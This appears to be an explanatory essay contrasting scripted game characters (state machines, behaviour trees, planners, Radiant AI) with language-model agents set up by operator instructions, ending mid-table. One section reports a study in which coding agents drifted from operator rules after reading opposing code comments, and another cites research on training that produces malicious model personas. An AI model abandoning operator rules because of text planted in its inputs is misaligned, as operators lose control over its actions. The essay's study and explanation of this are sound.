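# Scripted Non-Player Characters and Autonomous Agents Configured by Humans

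## Non-player characters, language-model agents and the question between them

A non-player character (NPC) is a character in a game that no player controls. In a video game, a program usually runs the character by following a script of conditions and responses that a developer wrote before the game started. A language-model agent is a newer kind of program. It sends a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) a text describing the situation, carries out the action named in the reply, adds the result to the text and repeats the process. A person sets up such an agent by writing a role, a goal and some rules in plain words.

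Both non-player characters and language-model agents follow something a person wrote in advance. Yet people commonly call the character scripted and the agent autonomous, meaning roughly that no person decides each of the agent's steps. Whether the two words mark a real difference depends on what the person wrote and how much that text leaves undecided.

### Two kinds of non-player character

The term "non-player character" comes from the tabletop role-playing games of the 1970s, especially *Dungeons & Dragons*, which Gary Gygax and Dave Arneson published in 1974. Each player speaks and acts for one adventurer, while a referee (later the "dungeon master" or "gamemaster") describes the world and plays everyone else. The Strong National Museum of Play's *NPCs are having a moment* discusses an original copy in the museum's collection. The first of the game's three booklets has a category of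 "Non-player characters", mostly fellow adventurers whom the players could hire, and the referee rolled dice in secret to see how loyal they stayed. In the third booklet, a barman passes on rumours for a few coins, and the referee makes up local legends as needed. Nobody has yet traced the first use of the phrase. Poole noted in his video-game column, *Trigger Happy*, that Merriam-Webster dates it only to 1991, seventeen years after the booklet.

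A non-player character in a tabletop game has a few fixed traits and is played by a human, the dungeon master. In *Role-Playing Games*, the game designer Chris Crawford writes that in the form as it stood before computers, the dungeon master had "considerable leeway in interpreting the rules". If a player offers to sing for the barman instead of paying him, the dungeon master decides on the spot how the barman reacts.

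When role-playing games moved to computers, a program replaced the dungeon master, and the characters became more predictable. The Strong National Museum of Play describes the typical result as a tavern keeper who mechanically washes crockery and repeats the same few sayings at every visit. The museum also holds a play tester's notes on *The Bard's Tale* (1985), in which an innkeeper was supposed to send players who asked for wine down to the cellar. In the tester's version, players could order the wine, but the innkeeper never mentioned the cellar. A human dungeon master would have noticed that the players were stuck and given them a hint, but the program had no line for this. Later characters did more. In *Ultima V* (1988), they went out to do business in the morning and closed the city gates at night, but they were still following a daily routine that a developer had given them.

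The term "non-player character" can refer to a person improvising from a short description or a program carrying out a script. In discussions of software, it nearly always means the program.

### What a language model does

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses all the text so far to compute which tokens are likely to come next. The program running the model adds one of them to the end, and the process repeats with the longer text. A reply of three hundred words takes several hundred repetitions.

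The predictions come from training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's answers are largely random. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, and repeats this over millions of sentences until the predictions become good. Some chance remains because "right", "around" and "back" would all fit the gap, so the same question can get different answers.

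Filling gaps produces only what engineers call a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers then refine it through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Much of the finished model's manner, including how it responds to requests, comes from this stage. The company or group that does all this is the model developer. Unlike a game developer, it does not write instructions by hand for each task. The model learns from data, and even specialists understand little of its inner workings, so if it refuses a bribe in a story, engineers cannot trace the refusal to a line of code.

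People usually configure a finished model by writing text rather than changing its weights. A system prompt is text placed before the conversation that tells the model its role, task and rules. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the apps for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, use one to supply the current date at the start of every conversation and to encourage habits such as putting code in a standard format. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also recommends using the system prompt to give the model a role, such as "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." The model processes this as more text, which changes which continuations are likely.

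### How a loop turns a model into an agent

A large language model (LLM) alone only produces text, so it needs tools to act. Tools are functions, such as a web search or a command on a computer, that the surrounding program runs when the model's output contains a call to them. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The operator is the person who writes the agent's initial instructions (the system prompt and any files loaded with it) and runs the agent.

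In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes in detail one such loop, that of the company's programming agent Codex. In his example, a user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to README.md, the file that usually introduces a software project. Codex first assembles a long text containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders it may change and when it must ask permission, and the name of the folder it is working in. The user's one-sentence request comes last. Material marked as coming from the system carries the most weight, followed by the developer's, the user's and finally the model's own earlier messages.

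Codex sends the text to the model, which returns some reasoning and a request to run a command that displays README.md. Codex runs the command, adds the request and the contents of the file to the end of the text, and sends it all to the model again. The model may then request another command, and a single turn can include hundreds of these requests. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of a request, here a report that the diagram is in place. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and a new turn starts with the entire history attached.

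The loop itself is scripted. It sends, runs, appends and repeats, and a programmer wrote every step. But the model generated the first action, opening the file, without the programmer or the user having specified it.

Some products that use language models do follow fixed steps. A company might have a model write an advertisement and then always translate it into another language. Anthropic calls such a system a workflow, because it runs through "predefined code paths", and keeps the word agent for systems in which the model directs the process. Many people use the word more loosely. The programmer Simon Willison praises the clarity of Anthropic's definition, and his main complaint about the word "agent" is that most people who use it assume everyone else shares their meaning (Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a short comment on Anthropic's piece). Something sold as an agent may therefore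 be more like the tavern keeper than its name suggests.

### A guard at a town gate

Suppose a game needs a guard at a town gate who must admit only people with a pass. A developer could write a script for him:

1. If a traveller comes near the gate, say "Halt. Show me your pass."
2. If the traveller has a pass, open the gate.
3. If the traveller has no pass, say "No pass, no entry" and keep the gate shut.
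4. If the traveller draws a weapon, ring the alarm bell.
5. If night falls, shut the gate until morning.

Or an operator could connect the guard to a language model, provide tools for speaking, opening and shutting the gate and ringing the bell, and write a paragraph:

> You are the guard at the town gate. Let in only people who carry a pass. Be civil, but do not let anyone talk you out of the rule. Shut the gate at night. If there is danger, ring the alarm bell.

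On an ordinary day the two guards would be hard to tell apart, since both admit a merchant with a pass and turn away a beggar without one. Then a woman arrives with a pass that rain has turned to pulp. In the script, a pass is an item that a traveller either has or lacks, so rule 2 applies and the gate opens, unless the developer wrote a rule for wet passes. The operator's paragraph doesn't cover wet passes either, but the model still has to produce a next step. It might open the gate, refuse, or ask her who issued the pass, and its choice might change from one day to the next.

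One can fairly say that both guards are scripted, though the second guard's script is enormously long and no one has read it. Without the operator's paragraph, there would be no second guard, only a model that could equally well play the beggar. The weights, the traveller's words and some chance determine whatever the paragraph leaves open, and the model developer had fixed the weights before the guard was put to use. The 1974 referee also relied on chance when rolling dice for the loyalty of hired adventurers, and nobody thinks dice are autonomous.

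The reply is that a script, in the ordinary sense, specifies what the character will do, while the operator's paragraph gives only a goal and some limits. The first guard's developer can point to the rule that opened the gate for the woman, but neither the second guard's operator nor the model developer can, since the model developer adjusted the model's parameters and wrote no rule about passes. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where the number of steps is hard to predict and "you can't hardcode a fixed path", so an operator who could have written the steps beforehand would have had little reason to use one.

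A dungeon master might play the tabletop guard from a note much like the operator's paragraph, and few players would say that the note had scripted the scene. But a dungeon master is a person who understands what a pass is for, and part of the disagreement is whether a model's output shows the same understanding. The second guard's freedom is also limited, because the operator gave him the task of guarding the gate, even if he may find his own way of doing it.

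### What depends on the answer

The most immediate consequence is that the first guard is easier to predict. Anyone who reads the five rules can work out what he will do in any situation the game can represent. The paragraph gives a fair idea of how the second guard will behave on an ordinary day, but much less idea of how he will treat the woman with the ruined pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems sometimes produce inconsistent outputs even from identical inputs, so someone who has watched the second guard handle one wet pass still cannot be sure how he will handle the next.

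The two guards need different tests. A tester can check the scripted guard's rules one by one, much as the tester of *The Bard's Tale* did when he ordered wine and waited to hear about the cellar. For the second guard, the tester has to send many different travellers to the gate, repeat the awkward cases and count the results, which may still mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real use. Anthropic warns that an agent's errors can compound and advises extensive trials in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no outside harm. It also describes stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds, as a common way to keep control. Even someone who thinks the agent is merely following a very long script has reason to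 take these precautions, because a script that nobody can read has to be tested from the outside.

Another question is who is responsible for what the guard does. In a game little is at stake, but agents also handle real files, purchases and customers, and an operator whose agent has done damage may be tempted to argue that it acted by itself. In civil cases, California's Civil Code now bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an artificial intelligence from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it narrow but targeted. The rule does not declare that such systems lack autonomy. Its definition covers systems that vary in their "level of autonomy" and that infer from their input how to generate an output, which probably excludes a plain list like the first guard's five rules.

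The text, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces with notes, still allows other defences. A defendant can bring evidence about causation, about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and about the comparative fault of other people or companies. An operator could therefore argue that the model developer is partly to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen what the guard would do with a ruined pass. The strength of either argument will depend partly on what the operator had already settled in its paragraph.

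## What a game script decides in advance

The gate guard's five rules are about the simplest script a developer could write. Developers can build such a character in several other ways, and the more elaborate methods leave more for the program to work out while the game runs.

### Dialogue trees and state machines

A dialogue tree is a branching conversation in which the developer writes both the character's lines and the replies the player can choose. For example, a guard begins with "Halt. Show me your pass." The reply "Here it is" appears only if the player has a pass, and choosing it opens the gate. If she picks "I've lost it", the guard answers "No pass, no entry", and two more replies appear. If she asks who issues new passes, he sends her to the town hall, and if she offers him ten coins, he tells her to move along.

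The program computes very little here. It checks whether the player has a pass, shows the matching replies and follows the branch the player picks. The woman with the ruined pass can't mention the rain because the developer gave her no line for it.

A finite-state machine covers a character's actions as well as his dialogue. The developer lists the states the guard can be in, such as watching the road or sounding the alarm, and the events that can happen to him. For each combination of state and event, the developer writes what the guard does and which state he enters next. With four states and six events, the guard needs 24 entries. The word after each arrow is his next state, and "let in" means opening the gate and shutting it again behind the traveller.

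| Event | Watching | Checking | Alarm | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A traveller arrives | Say "Halt. Show me your pass." → Checking | Say "Wait your turn." → Checking | Say "Stay back!" → Alarm | Say "Come back in the morning." → Night |
| A traveller shows a pass | Let in → Watching | Let in → Watching | Do nothing → Alarm | Do nothing → Night |
| A traveller fails to show a pass | Do nothing → Watching | Say "No pass, no entry." → Watching | Do nothing → Alarm | Do nothing → Night |
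| A traveller draws a weapon | Ring the bell → Alarm | Ring the bell → Alarm | Keep ringing → Alarm | Ring the bell → Alarm |
| Night falls | Bar the gate → Night | Say "We're closed." and bar the gate → Night | Keep ringing → Alarm | Do nothing → Night |
| Morning comes | Do nothing → Watching | Do nothing → Checking | Stop the bell → Watching | Unbar the gate → Watching |

A tester can put the guard in each state, trigger each event and compare the result with the table, which takes 24 checks. The table's entries also determine what happens over a series of events. If a man arrives, draws a knife and then holds up a valid pass, the guard goes from Watching to Checking to Alarm. A pass has no effect in Alarm, so the gate stays shut. The guard's only memory is his current state, so once he has refused a beggar and gone back to Watching, the program has no record of the beggar.

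The table also has a fault that the developer wrote by accident, and a careful reader can find it without running the game. Only morning ends the alarm, so if someone draws a sword an hour after sunrise, the bell rings until the next morning.

Tables like this grow quickly. A fifth state needs six new entries, and a seventh event then needs five more, which makes 35. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes how this growth affected *No One Lives Forever 2*, an earlier game from Orkin's studio, Monolith Productions. Each of a character's goals had its own state machine. Late in development, the team decided that characters should switch on the light when they entered a dark room, so the programmers had to revisit the state machine for every goal. The goals also shared no information. If a player shot a man working at a desk, only the "work" goal recorded that he was sitting, so he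 finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and then fell to the floor.

### Behaviour trees and scored actions

A behaviour tree arranges the same kind of decisions by priority. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games*, describe four basic parts. A condition checks a fact about the game, and a task carries out an action. A sequence runs its parts in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A selector tries its branches from the top and stops at the first that succeeds. The guard's tree might look like this:

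```
selector
    sequence
        condition: someone nearby has drawn a weapon
        task: ring the alarm bell
    sequence
        condition: it is night
        task: keep the gate shut
    sequence
        condition: a traveller is waiting and the guard has not spoken
        task: say "Halt. Show me your pass."
    sequence
        condition: the waiting traveller has a pass
        task: open the gate
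    sequence
        condition: a traveller is waiting
        task: say "No pass, no entry."
    task: watch the road
```

The game runs through the tree repeatedly. A shared store called a blackboard records whether the guard has already spoken to this traveller. The developer wrote the alarm once, at the top of the tree, whereas the table needed it in all four states. The guard also behaves differently after a scare. As soon as the man puts his knife away, the top branch fails and the guard goes back to checking passes.

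The program only finds the first branch that fits. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner*, consider behaviour trees a clear improvement on state machines because they are easier to extend and reuse. But large trees are hard to debug, and the developer still has to spell out the whole decision process, including the order of the branches. If the developer moved the pass check above the weapon check, the guard would open the gate to an armed robber with a valid pass.

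In a utility system, the developer doesn't fix the order. The program gives each possible action a score based on the situation and picks the highest. Suppose the game measures how readable a pass is and how threatening its owner looks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The woman with the wet pass has a readability of 0.4 and a threat of 0.1. With some made-up formulas, the guard's options score as follows:

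| Action | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 10 × readability − 5 × threat | 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Ask who issued the pass | 20 × readability × (1 − readability) | 20 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 4.8 |
| Refuse | 4 × (1 − readability) + 5 × threat | 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.9 |
| Ring the bell | 10 × threat | 1.0 |

The guard asks who issued the pass because the developer's formula gives questions a higher score when a pass is neither clearly good nor clearly useless. The developer wrote no rule telling him to question people with wet passes. With a dry pass (readability 1), opening the gate scores 9.5, well above his other options, so he opens it.

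The formulas also have consequences that the developer may never have noticed. At a readability of 0.54, the guard still questions the woman, and at 0.55 he opens the gate. Nobody chose that threshold, but anyone can calculate it from the formulas. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir say that utility systems make believable decisions even in situations the developer did not expect. But the guard can still only do one of the four things on the list, and he can only take into account what the developer decided to measure, so his scores stay the same if the woman is crying.

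### A plan that nobody wrote down

The methods so far choose one action at a time from what the developer has laid out, whereas a planner puts several actions together. In goal-oriented action planning, the developer writes the goals and writes each action separately, with preconditions (what must already be true), effects (what it makes true) and a cost. The program then searches for the series of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal with the lowest total cost.

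Suppose that whenever someone draws a weapon, the guard has the goal "the town is warned", and that he has these six actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring the bell | Guard on the ground, bell rope whole | Town warned | 1 |
| Shut the gate | Guard on the ground | Gate shut | 1 |
| Take a torch | Guard on the ground | Guard has a torch | 1 |
| Climb the tower | Guard on the ground, gate shut | Guard on the tower | 2 |
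| Light the beacon | Guard on the tower, guard has a torch | Town warned | 1 |
| Run to the barracks | Guard on the ground | Town warned | 8 |

Normally the guard rings the bell, at a cost of 1. Suppose a robber cuts the bell rope and then draws his sword while the gate is open. We can work out the guard's plan backwards from the goal. He can no longer ring the bell, so he has to light the beacon or run to the barracks. To light the beacon, he has to be on the tower with a torch. He may climb the tower only if the gate is shut, and he has to take the torch before he leaves the ground. So he shuts the gate, takes a torch, climbs the tower and lights the beacon, at a total cost of 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5, compared with 8 for running to the barracks.

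The developer never wrote that series of steps. They may have added the torch for night patrols and the beacon for guiding travellers in fog, without thinking about a cut rope. *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (Orkin, 2003) describes the difference as such characters deciding "not only what to do, but how to do it".

The planner can combine actions in new ways but can't create any, so it can't help the woman with the wet pass unless the developer also wrote an action such as "ask who issued the pass".

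### The soldiers of *F.E.A.R.*

Orkin built a planner of this kind for *F.E.A.R.*, a shooting game that Monolith released in 2005, and described how it worked in a 2006 paper. The enemy soldiers still ran on a state machine, but it had only three states, which amounted to moving somewhere and playing an animation. The planner decided when to switch between them. It searched using A*, a method that games normally use to find the shortest route across a map, with situations in place of locations and actions in place of roads.

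A character placed in a level with no goals did nothing. Orkin then describes three characters with the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy, but different sets of actions. The soldier walked through a warehouse and fired when he saw the player. The assassin made himself invisible, clung to a wall and then jumped down to attack with his fists. The rat patrolled like the soldier but never attacked. None of its actions could kill the enemy, so the planner found no plan for that goal and the rat fell back on patrolling.

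When a plan failed, the program made another. In one of Orkin's examples, a soldier tries to come through a door that the player is holding shut. He pushes it and fails, then kicks it and fails again. The program records each failure in the soldier's working memory and takes it into account in the next plan. In the end, he dives through a window and attacks at close range.

Players credited these soldiers with abilities the program did not give them. Orkin explains that *F.E.A.R.* had no flanking behaviour, although the soldiers seemed to outflank the player. A soldier who had lost his cover moved to the nearest valid cover he was aware of, and if a wall stood in the way, his route might bring him out at the player's side. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements, but the program had no means of sending any. The player would meet more soldiers further on anyway and assume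 that the survivor had called them. When a player on a forum marvelled that the soldiers understood each other's orders, Orkin commented that it was "all smoke and mirrors". The program selected the soldiers' spoken lines after it had selected their actions.

Some unscripted behavior in *F.E.A.R.* was not a decision by a soldier. No one wrote the use of the window or the flanking as a sequence. The program selected the window as a way to reach the player, but the flanking was a side effect of a plan to reach cover.

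Orkin writes that existing techniques could have produced any single behaviour in the game, but that managing all the combinations was difficult. Monolith had one programmer for the characters' behaviour, and with the planner he didn't have to write out the transitions by hand. He gave up control over the exact steps in return for less work, as a manager might when delegating.

Games can therefore script characters to different degrees. The writer of a dialogue tree writes every line and every branch. A designer who uses a planner lets it choose the order of the steps, and sometimes the steps themselves, but still supplies every available action, every goal, and the weights and priorities that determine which plan it follows.

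### Why dice do not give the guard a choice

A developer who finds the guard too predictable could add randomness. When the woman arrives with her wet pass, the program could choose randomly between the two highest-scoring actions, with probabilities proportional to their scores. The guard would then question her about 58 per cent of the time (4.8 ÷ 8.3) and otherwise open the gate. Two players with the same wet pass might get different treatment, and neither could predict which.

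The guard has no more say than before. The developer wrote both options and the formulas that produce the odds, and a random number picks between them. Unlike a person who tosses a coin to settle a question, the guard didn't choose to leave the decision to chance. Nothing about him, his task or the woman explains why he opened the gate this time and not the last. Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed, so with the same seed and the same events, the guard does the same thing again.

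The developer still sets the odds when they depend on the character's circumstances. In *The Sims 3* (2009), unhappy characters were more likely than happy ones to pick a low-scoring action. A designer wrote this link between mood and odds, which makes the randomness more lifelike because people in a bad mood do make worse decisions.

In *No One Lives Forever 2*, enemies ran to cover and then popped in and out at random, which Orkin compares to a shooting gallery. For *F.E.A.R.*, the team wanted the soldiers to do everything for a reason, so the soldiers left cover only when they were threatened and other cover was available. This made them look more purposeful, although a rule now determined what had been left to chance. Randomness makes a character harder to predict without leaving any decision to the character.

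### Radiant AI in *Oblivion*

Bethesda's role-playing game *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* (2006) is a less clear case. Radiant AI, the system that runs its characters' daily lives, has a reputation for producing characters who did as they pleased. The developers' accounts of the system come mostly from interviews and are much less exact than Orkin's paper.

UESPWiki's *Oblivion Fan Interview* is a transcript of answers that Bethesda gave to fans during development. It refers to a quest in the previous game, *Morrowind*, in which a character named Fargoth sneaks around, steals a ring and hides it in a tree stump. Making him do this properly took a lot of scripting, and Bethesda wanted Radiant AI to produce that sort of behaviour without any. According to the interview, it worked, but players who weren't told what the character was doing would not have noticed or would have found it very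 odd.

Bethesda's Ashley Cheng said in GamingNexus' *Elder Scrolls IV Oblivion Interview* that the developers gave the characters general goals, such as eating in a certain city at a certain time. Cheng also claimed that the system let them "think on their own". A story from the producer Gavin Carter, in GameBanshee's *The Elder Scrolls IV*, suggests that the developers were still in charge. While preparing a demonstration, he accidentally changed a general instruction about when the people of a town should go and find lunch. When he loaded the game, his mistake had sent everyone in the town to the same place, though they may have found their own way there.

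In GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion*, the designer Emil Pagliarulo tells the best-known story about Radiant AI. During one quest, the player was supposed to meet a merchant who sold skooma, a drug in the game. In testing, the merchant was often dead before the player reached him, because characters from a nearby drug den had no skooma and killed him to get it. Pagliarulo complained that the characters were sometimes so "smart and determined" that they ruined quests, and the developers toned them down.

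The story therefore has a named source who worked on the game, but it is about an unfinished version. The GamesBeat writer had spent more than 200 hours with the released game and could readily recall only one example of unusual behaviour, a fight to the death between two archers in a forest. Anyone who cites the dead merchant as something that happens in *Oblivion* is probably describing a version that few people outside Bethesda played.

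Some odd behaviour survived elsewhere. In FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an "enormous" investment* (2025), Bruce Nesmith, the lead designer of the next game in the series, *Skyrim*, recalls talking to a character in *Oblivion* when a guard ran past outside, shouting "You can't get away with that!" at a deer. He adds that an enemy in *Skyrim* would sometimes run mid-fight to a treasure chest meant for the player, take a better weapon and attack the player with it.

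The goblin wars in *Oblivion* are scripted, though they could easily be mistaken for characters acting on their own. If the player steals one tribe's sacred staff and leaves it in another tribe's lair, the two tribes go to war. This can surprise the player but would not surprise the designer, Kurt Kuhlmann, who speaks of the system's "scripted nature" in Gamereactor's *Oblivion's goblin wars stretched the limits of the game's systems*. He originally designed it for a single side quest, according to PC Gamer's *Oblivion's forgotten goblin wars system*.

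The merchant's death did surprise the designers. But Bethesda had given the customers their wish for skooma, in a game whose characters could fight and kill, and nobody had thought through the combination. Like the soldier diving through the window, the customers found a means that the designers had not written down, though this time the designers didn't want it. Bethesda was then able to change the settings, and the murders stopped being a problem for the quest.

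### An opponent trained by reward

Some game opponents have no script in any of these forms. Xu and colleagues mention OpenAI Five, which played the team game *Dota 2*, and AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in *StarCraft II*. Developers trained both through reinforcement learning, rewarding good play over an enormous number of games. OpenAI Five developed its team strategies during this training, without a programmer writing them beforehand.

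A developer could train a gate guard in the same way. The guard might get 1 point for admitting someone with a genuine pass, lose 5 points for admitting anyone else and get nothing for turning a person away. At first he would open and shut the gate roughly at random. After many thousands of travellers, he would probably admit most people with genuine passes, though the developer never wrote "if the traveller has a pass, open the gate".

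The guard's response to wet passes would depend on how often they had been genuine in training. If half were genuine, opening the gate would earn him 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 points on average, so a well-trained guard would turn those travellers away. If nine in ten were genuine, opening it would earn 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points, and he would let them in. The developer set the threshold at five in six without noticing, by making the penalty for a wrong admission five times the reward for a right one.

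The utility system also had a boundary that nobody planned, but people could inspect its formula. The trained guard's behavior depends on learned weights, which contain no readable rule for wet passes. If he never saw a wet pass in training, nobody can be sure how he will react to the first one. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir warn that this kind of training can produce unpredictable results.

This guard is hard to call scripted, because he learned how to earn points through practice. Nobody wrote down his responses, or even the effects of his actions, as a developer would for a planner. But the developer still decided which actions he had, what he could observe, which travellers he practised on and what earned points.

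The trained guard also can't take instructions in words. If the mayor decides that musicians may enter without a pass on market days, the scripted guard's developer can add a rule, but the trained guard's developer has to change the scoring, add musicians and market days to the practice games, and train him again.

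## What initial instructions decide in a language-model agent

If a language model runs the guard, the operator can add the mayor's wish about musicians to its instructions in one sentence, "On market days, let musicians in without a pass," without retraining the model. When a fiddler arrives, that sentence changes the odds of what the model produces next. No part of the program looks it up the way a state machine looks up an entry in its table.

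### From text to action

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a conditional probability distribution:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Each w is a token and the upright bar means "given", so the formula is the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. An agent's action is a short run of tokens, such as the name of a tool and a setting for it. The action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives "gate" a probability of 0.4 as the next token, and gives "open" a probability of 0.75 after "gate". The probability that the guard opens the gate is then 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

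For the agent as a whole, we can write:

p(action | instructions, history)

The result depends on p, the instructions and the history. The model developer's training fixed p, the function that turns a text into odds. The operator wrote the instructions. The history is everything the agent has received and written since it started, including travellers' words, tool results and the model's earlier output.

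The operator therefore supplies only part of the input to a function that somebody else has already shaped.

### A wounded child without a pass

Suppose the operator writes a fuller version of the guard's instructions:

> You are the guard at the town gate. Let in only people who carry a pass. Look at each pass before you open the gate, and shut the gate behind each traveller. Be civil, but do not let anyone talk you out of the rule. If someone has no pass, send them to the clerk's hut by the road. Shut the gate at sunset and open it at sunrise. If you see a drawn weapon or a fire, ring the alarm bell.

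A girl of about eight limps up the road with a bleeding leg and no pass. The scripted guard says "No pass, no entry" and keeps the gate shut. She is also barred under the operator's text if "only" allows no exceptions, but the operator never considered a case like hers. A guard who keeps the gate shut still has to do something about her. Sending her to the clerk's hut would follow the text exactly, but most people would find it absurd.

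The model still has to produce some action. The middle column below gives made-up odds under the current instructions. The last column shows how the odds might change if the operator added "Make no exceptions, even in an emergency."

| Action | Original instructions | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Ask her what happened | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Keep the gate shut and ring the bell for help | 0.25 | 0.45 |
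| Send her to the clerk's hut | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The instructions don't mention children or wounds, so the low odds of sending her to the clerk must come from training. The model learned from a large amount of human writing, in which people usually help a bleeding child. The model developer then rewarded helpful and thoughtful answers, probably without considering scenes at a town gate. Another developer's model might give quite different odds for the same instructions.

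In the table, the extra sentence cuts the chance that the gate opens from 30 per cent to 5, but does not eliminate it. An operator who needs the gate to stay shut every time has to put the check in the surrounding program, for instance by programming the gate tool to work only with a valid pass.

### When training, instructions and surroundings conflict

When all three influences favor the same action, it is hard to tell which one produced it. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) set the influences against each other in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave programming agents a rule in AGENTS.md, a file that the agent software adds to the system prompt, and then twelve tasks in sequence. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. They ran each version ten times with each of three models.

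One rule favoured speed over security: the agent was to rely on a stored login instead of checking the user's credentials again before sensitive operations. When the code contained comments in favour of more security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its runs at first and in all of them by the ninth task. The other two models, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, mostly followed it. When the rule instead required security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini showed no comparable drift.

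Another rule required the agents to pass on users' records with the personal details left in. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost always followed it until the code included comments with privacy objections, and then they often removed the details. Grok Code Fast 1 had the opposite instruction, to protect privacy, but sometimes exported the full records under pressure from opposing comments.

The comments caused the differences between runs of the same model, while differences between models given the same text most likely come from their training. The programs were small, and each rule forced a choice between two options. Many people would also side with the agents that broke the rules, since skipping security checks is usually bad practice. But the operator had asked the agents to skip them, and a few comments from strangers were enough to change what an agent did. A traveller at the gate could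 try the same thing by telling the guard that no decent man would leave a child outside.

### Playing a character from a brief

The guard also does many things that are neither in his instructions nor a matter of right and wrong. He might grumble about the cold or call the girl "little one". Shanahan and colleagues explain this as role play. The training data include a huge number of characters from novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews. If a text begins by describing a gate guard, the most plausible continuation is what such a guard would say and do. The instructions specify a kind of character, and the model fills in the details from its training data. The conversation can later add to the description or override it, so a traveller can talk the guard into becoming a different character.

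Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which have not been post-trained. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to post-trained models such as Anthropic's. In this account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and post-training refines one of them, "the Assistant", which is the character users normally meet.

Some of their evidence comes from training experiments. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it also began to say in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people. Someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. When the requests in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, the effect disappeared, because the model was then doing what it was asked.

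Marks and colleagues also cite work that found patterns of activity inside models for traits such as flattery. Both training data and system prompts can strengthen or weaken these patterns. If that holds generally, the operator's instructions act on some of the same internal mechanisms as the developer's training, but only while the instructions are in the text. The guard would then be the Assistant playing a guard, which might help explain why he is reluctant to leave a child outside.

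A character may not explain everything the model does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and describe several competing views. At one extreme, the model has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it has no aims and runs the character much as a computer runs a program. In between, post-training might have produced a simple mechanism that switches between characters to achieve a result that none of them wants.

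One experiment by Marks and colleagues doesn't fit easily with the simplest version of the account. They wrote a user's message that said it would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model complete it. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In repeated versions of the test, the base model gave the two results roughly equal odds. The model was completing the user's sentence rather than speaking as the Assistant, yet a preference from post-training still affected the outcome. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle the matter.

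When a model makes a mistake that few people would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is playing its character badly. They may well be right, but explaining mistakes this way leaves few observations that could count against their account. A system can also pursue a goal without playing a character, as game programs that learned only from rewards do. They accept that longer post-training could make the character a poorer guide to what a model does.

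Even so, role play describes the guard at the gate rather well. A gamemaster with the same short brief would also invent the grumbling and decide what to do about the child. Shanahan and colleagues likewise compare the model to an improvising performer rather than an actor with a script. But a gamemaster can decide something privately and stick to it, whereas for a model only what is already in the text is fixed.

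Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A model playing the first part gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the guesser gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time. Similarly, the guard might tell a traveller that his daughter's name is "Anna" in one run and "Marta" in another, though once "Anna" is in the text, he will probably stay with it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could avoid the problem by writing its choice down where the other player can't see it.

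### OpenClaw's files

OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language-model agent to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and runs it on a computer that the user controls. It relies heavily on writing things down. Because the model retains nothing from one session to the next, OpenClaw keeps the agent's character, rules and memories in ordinary text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by a research group at Northeastern University that runs several such agents, describes the main ones. The gate guard's files might look like this:

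| File | What it holds | A line from the guard's file |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Character, values and tone | "You are gruff but kind." |
| AGENTS.md | Rules of conduct | "Let in only people who carry a pass." |
| MEMORY.md | Things worth keeping for the long term | "The miller's pass runs out in June." |
| Daily logs | Notes on each day's events | "Turned away two men at noon." |

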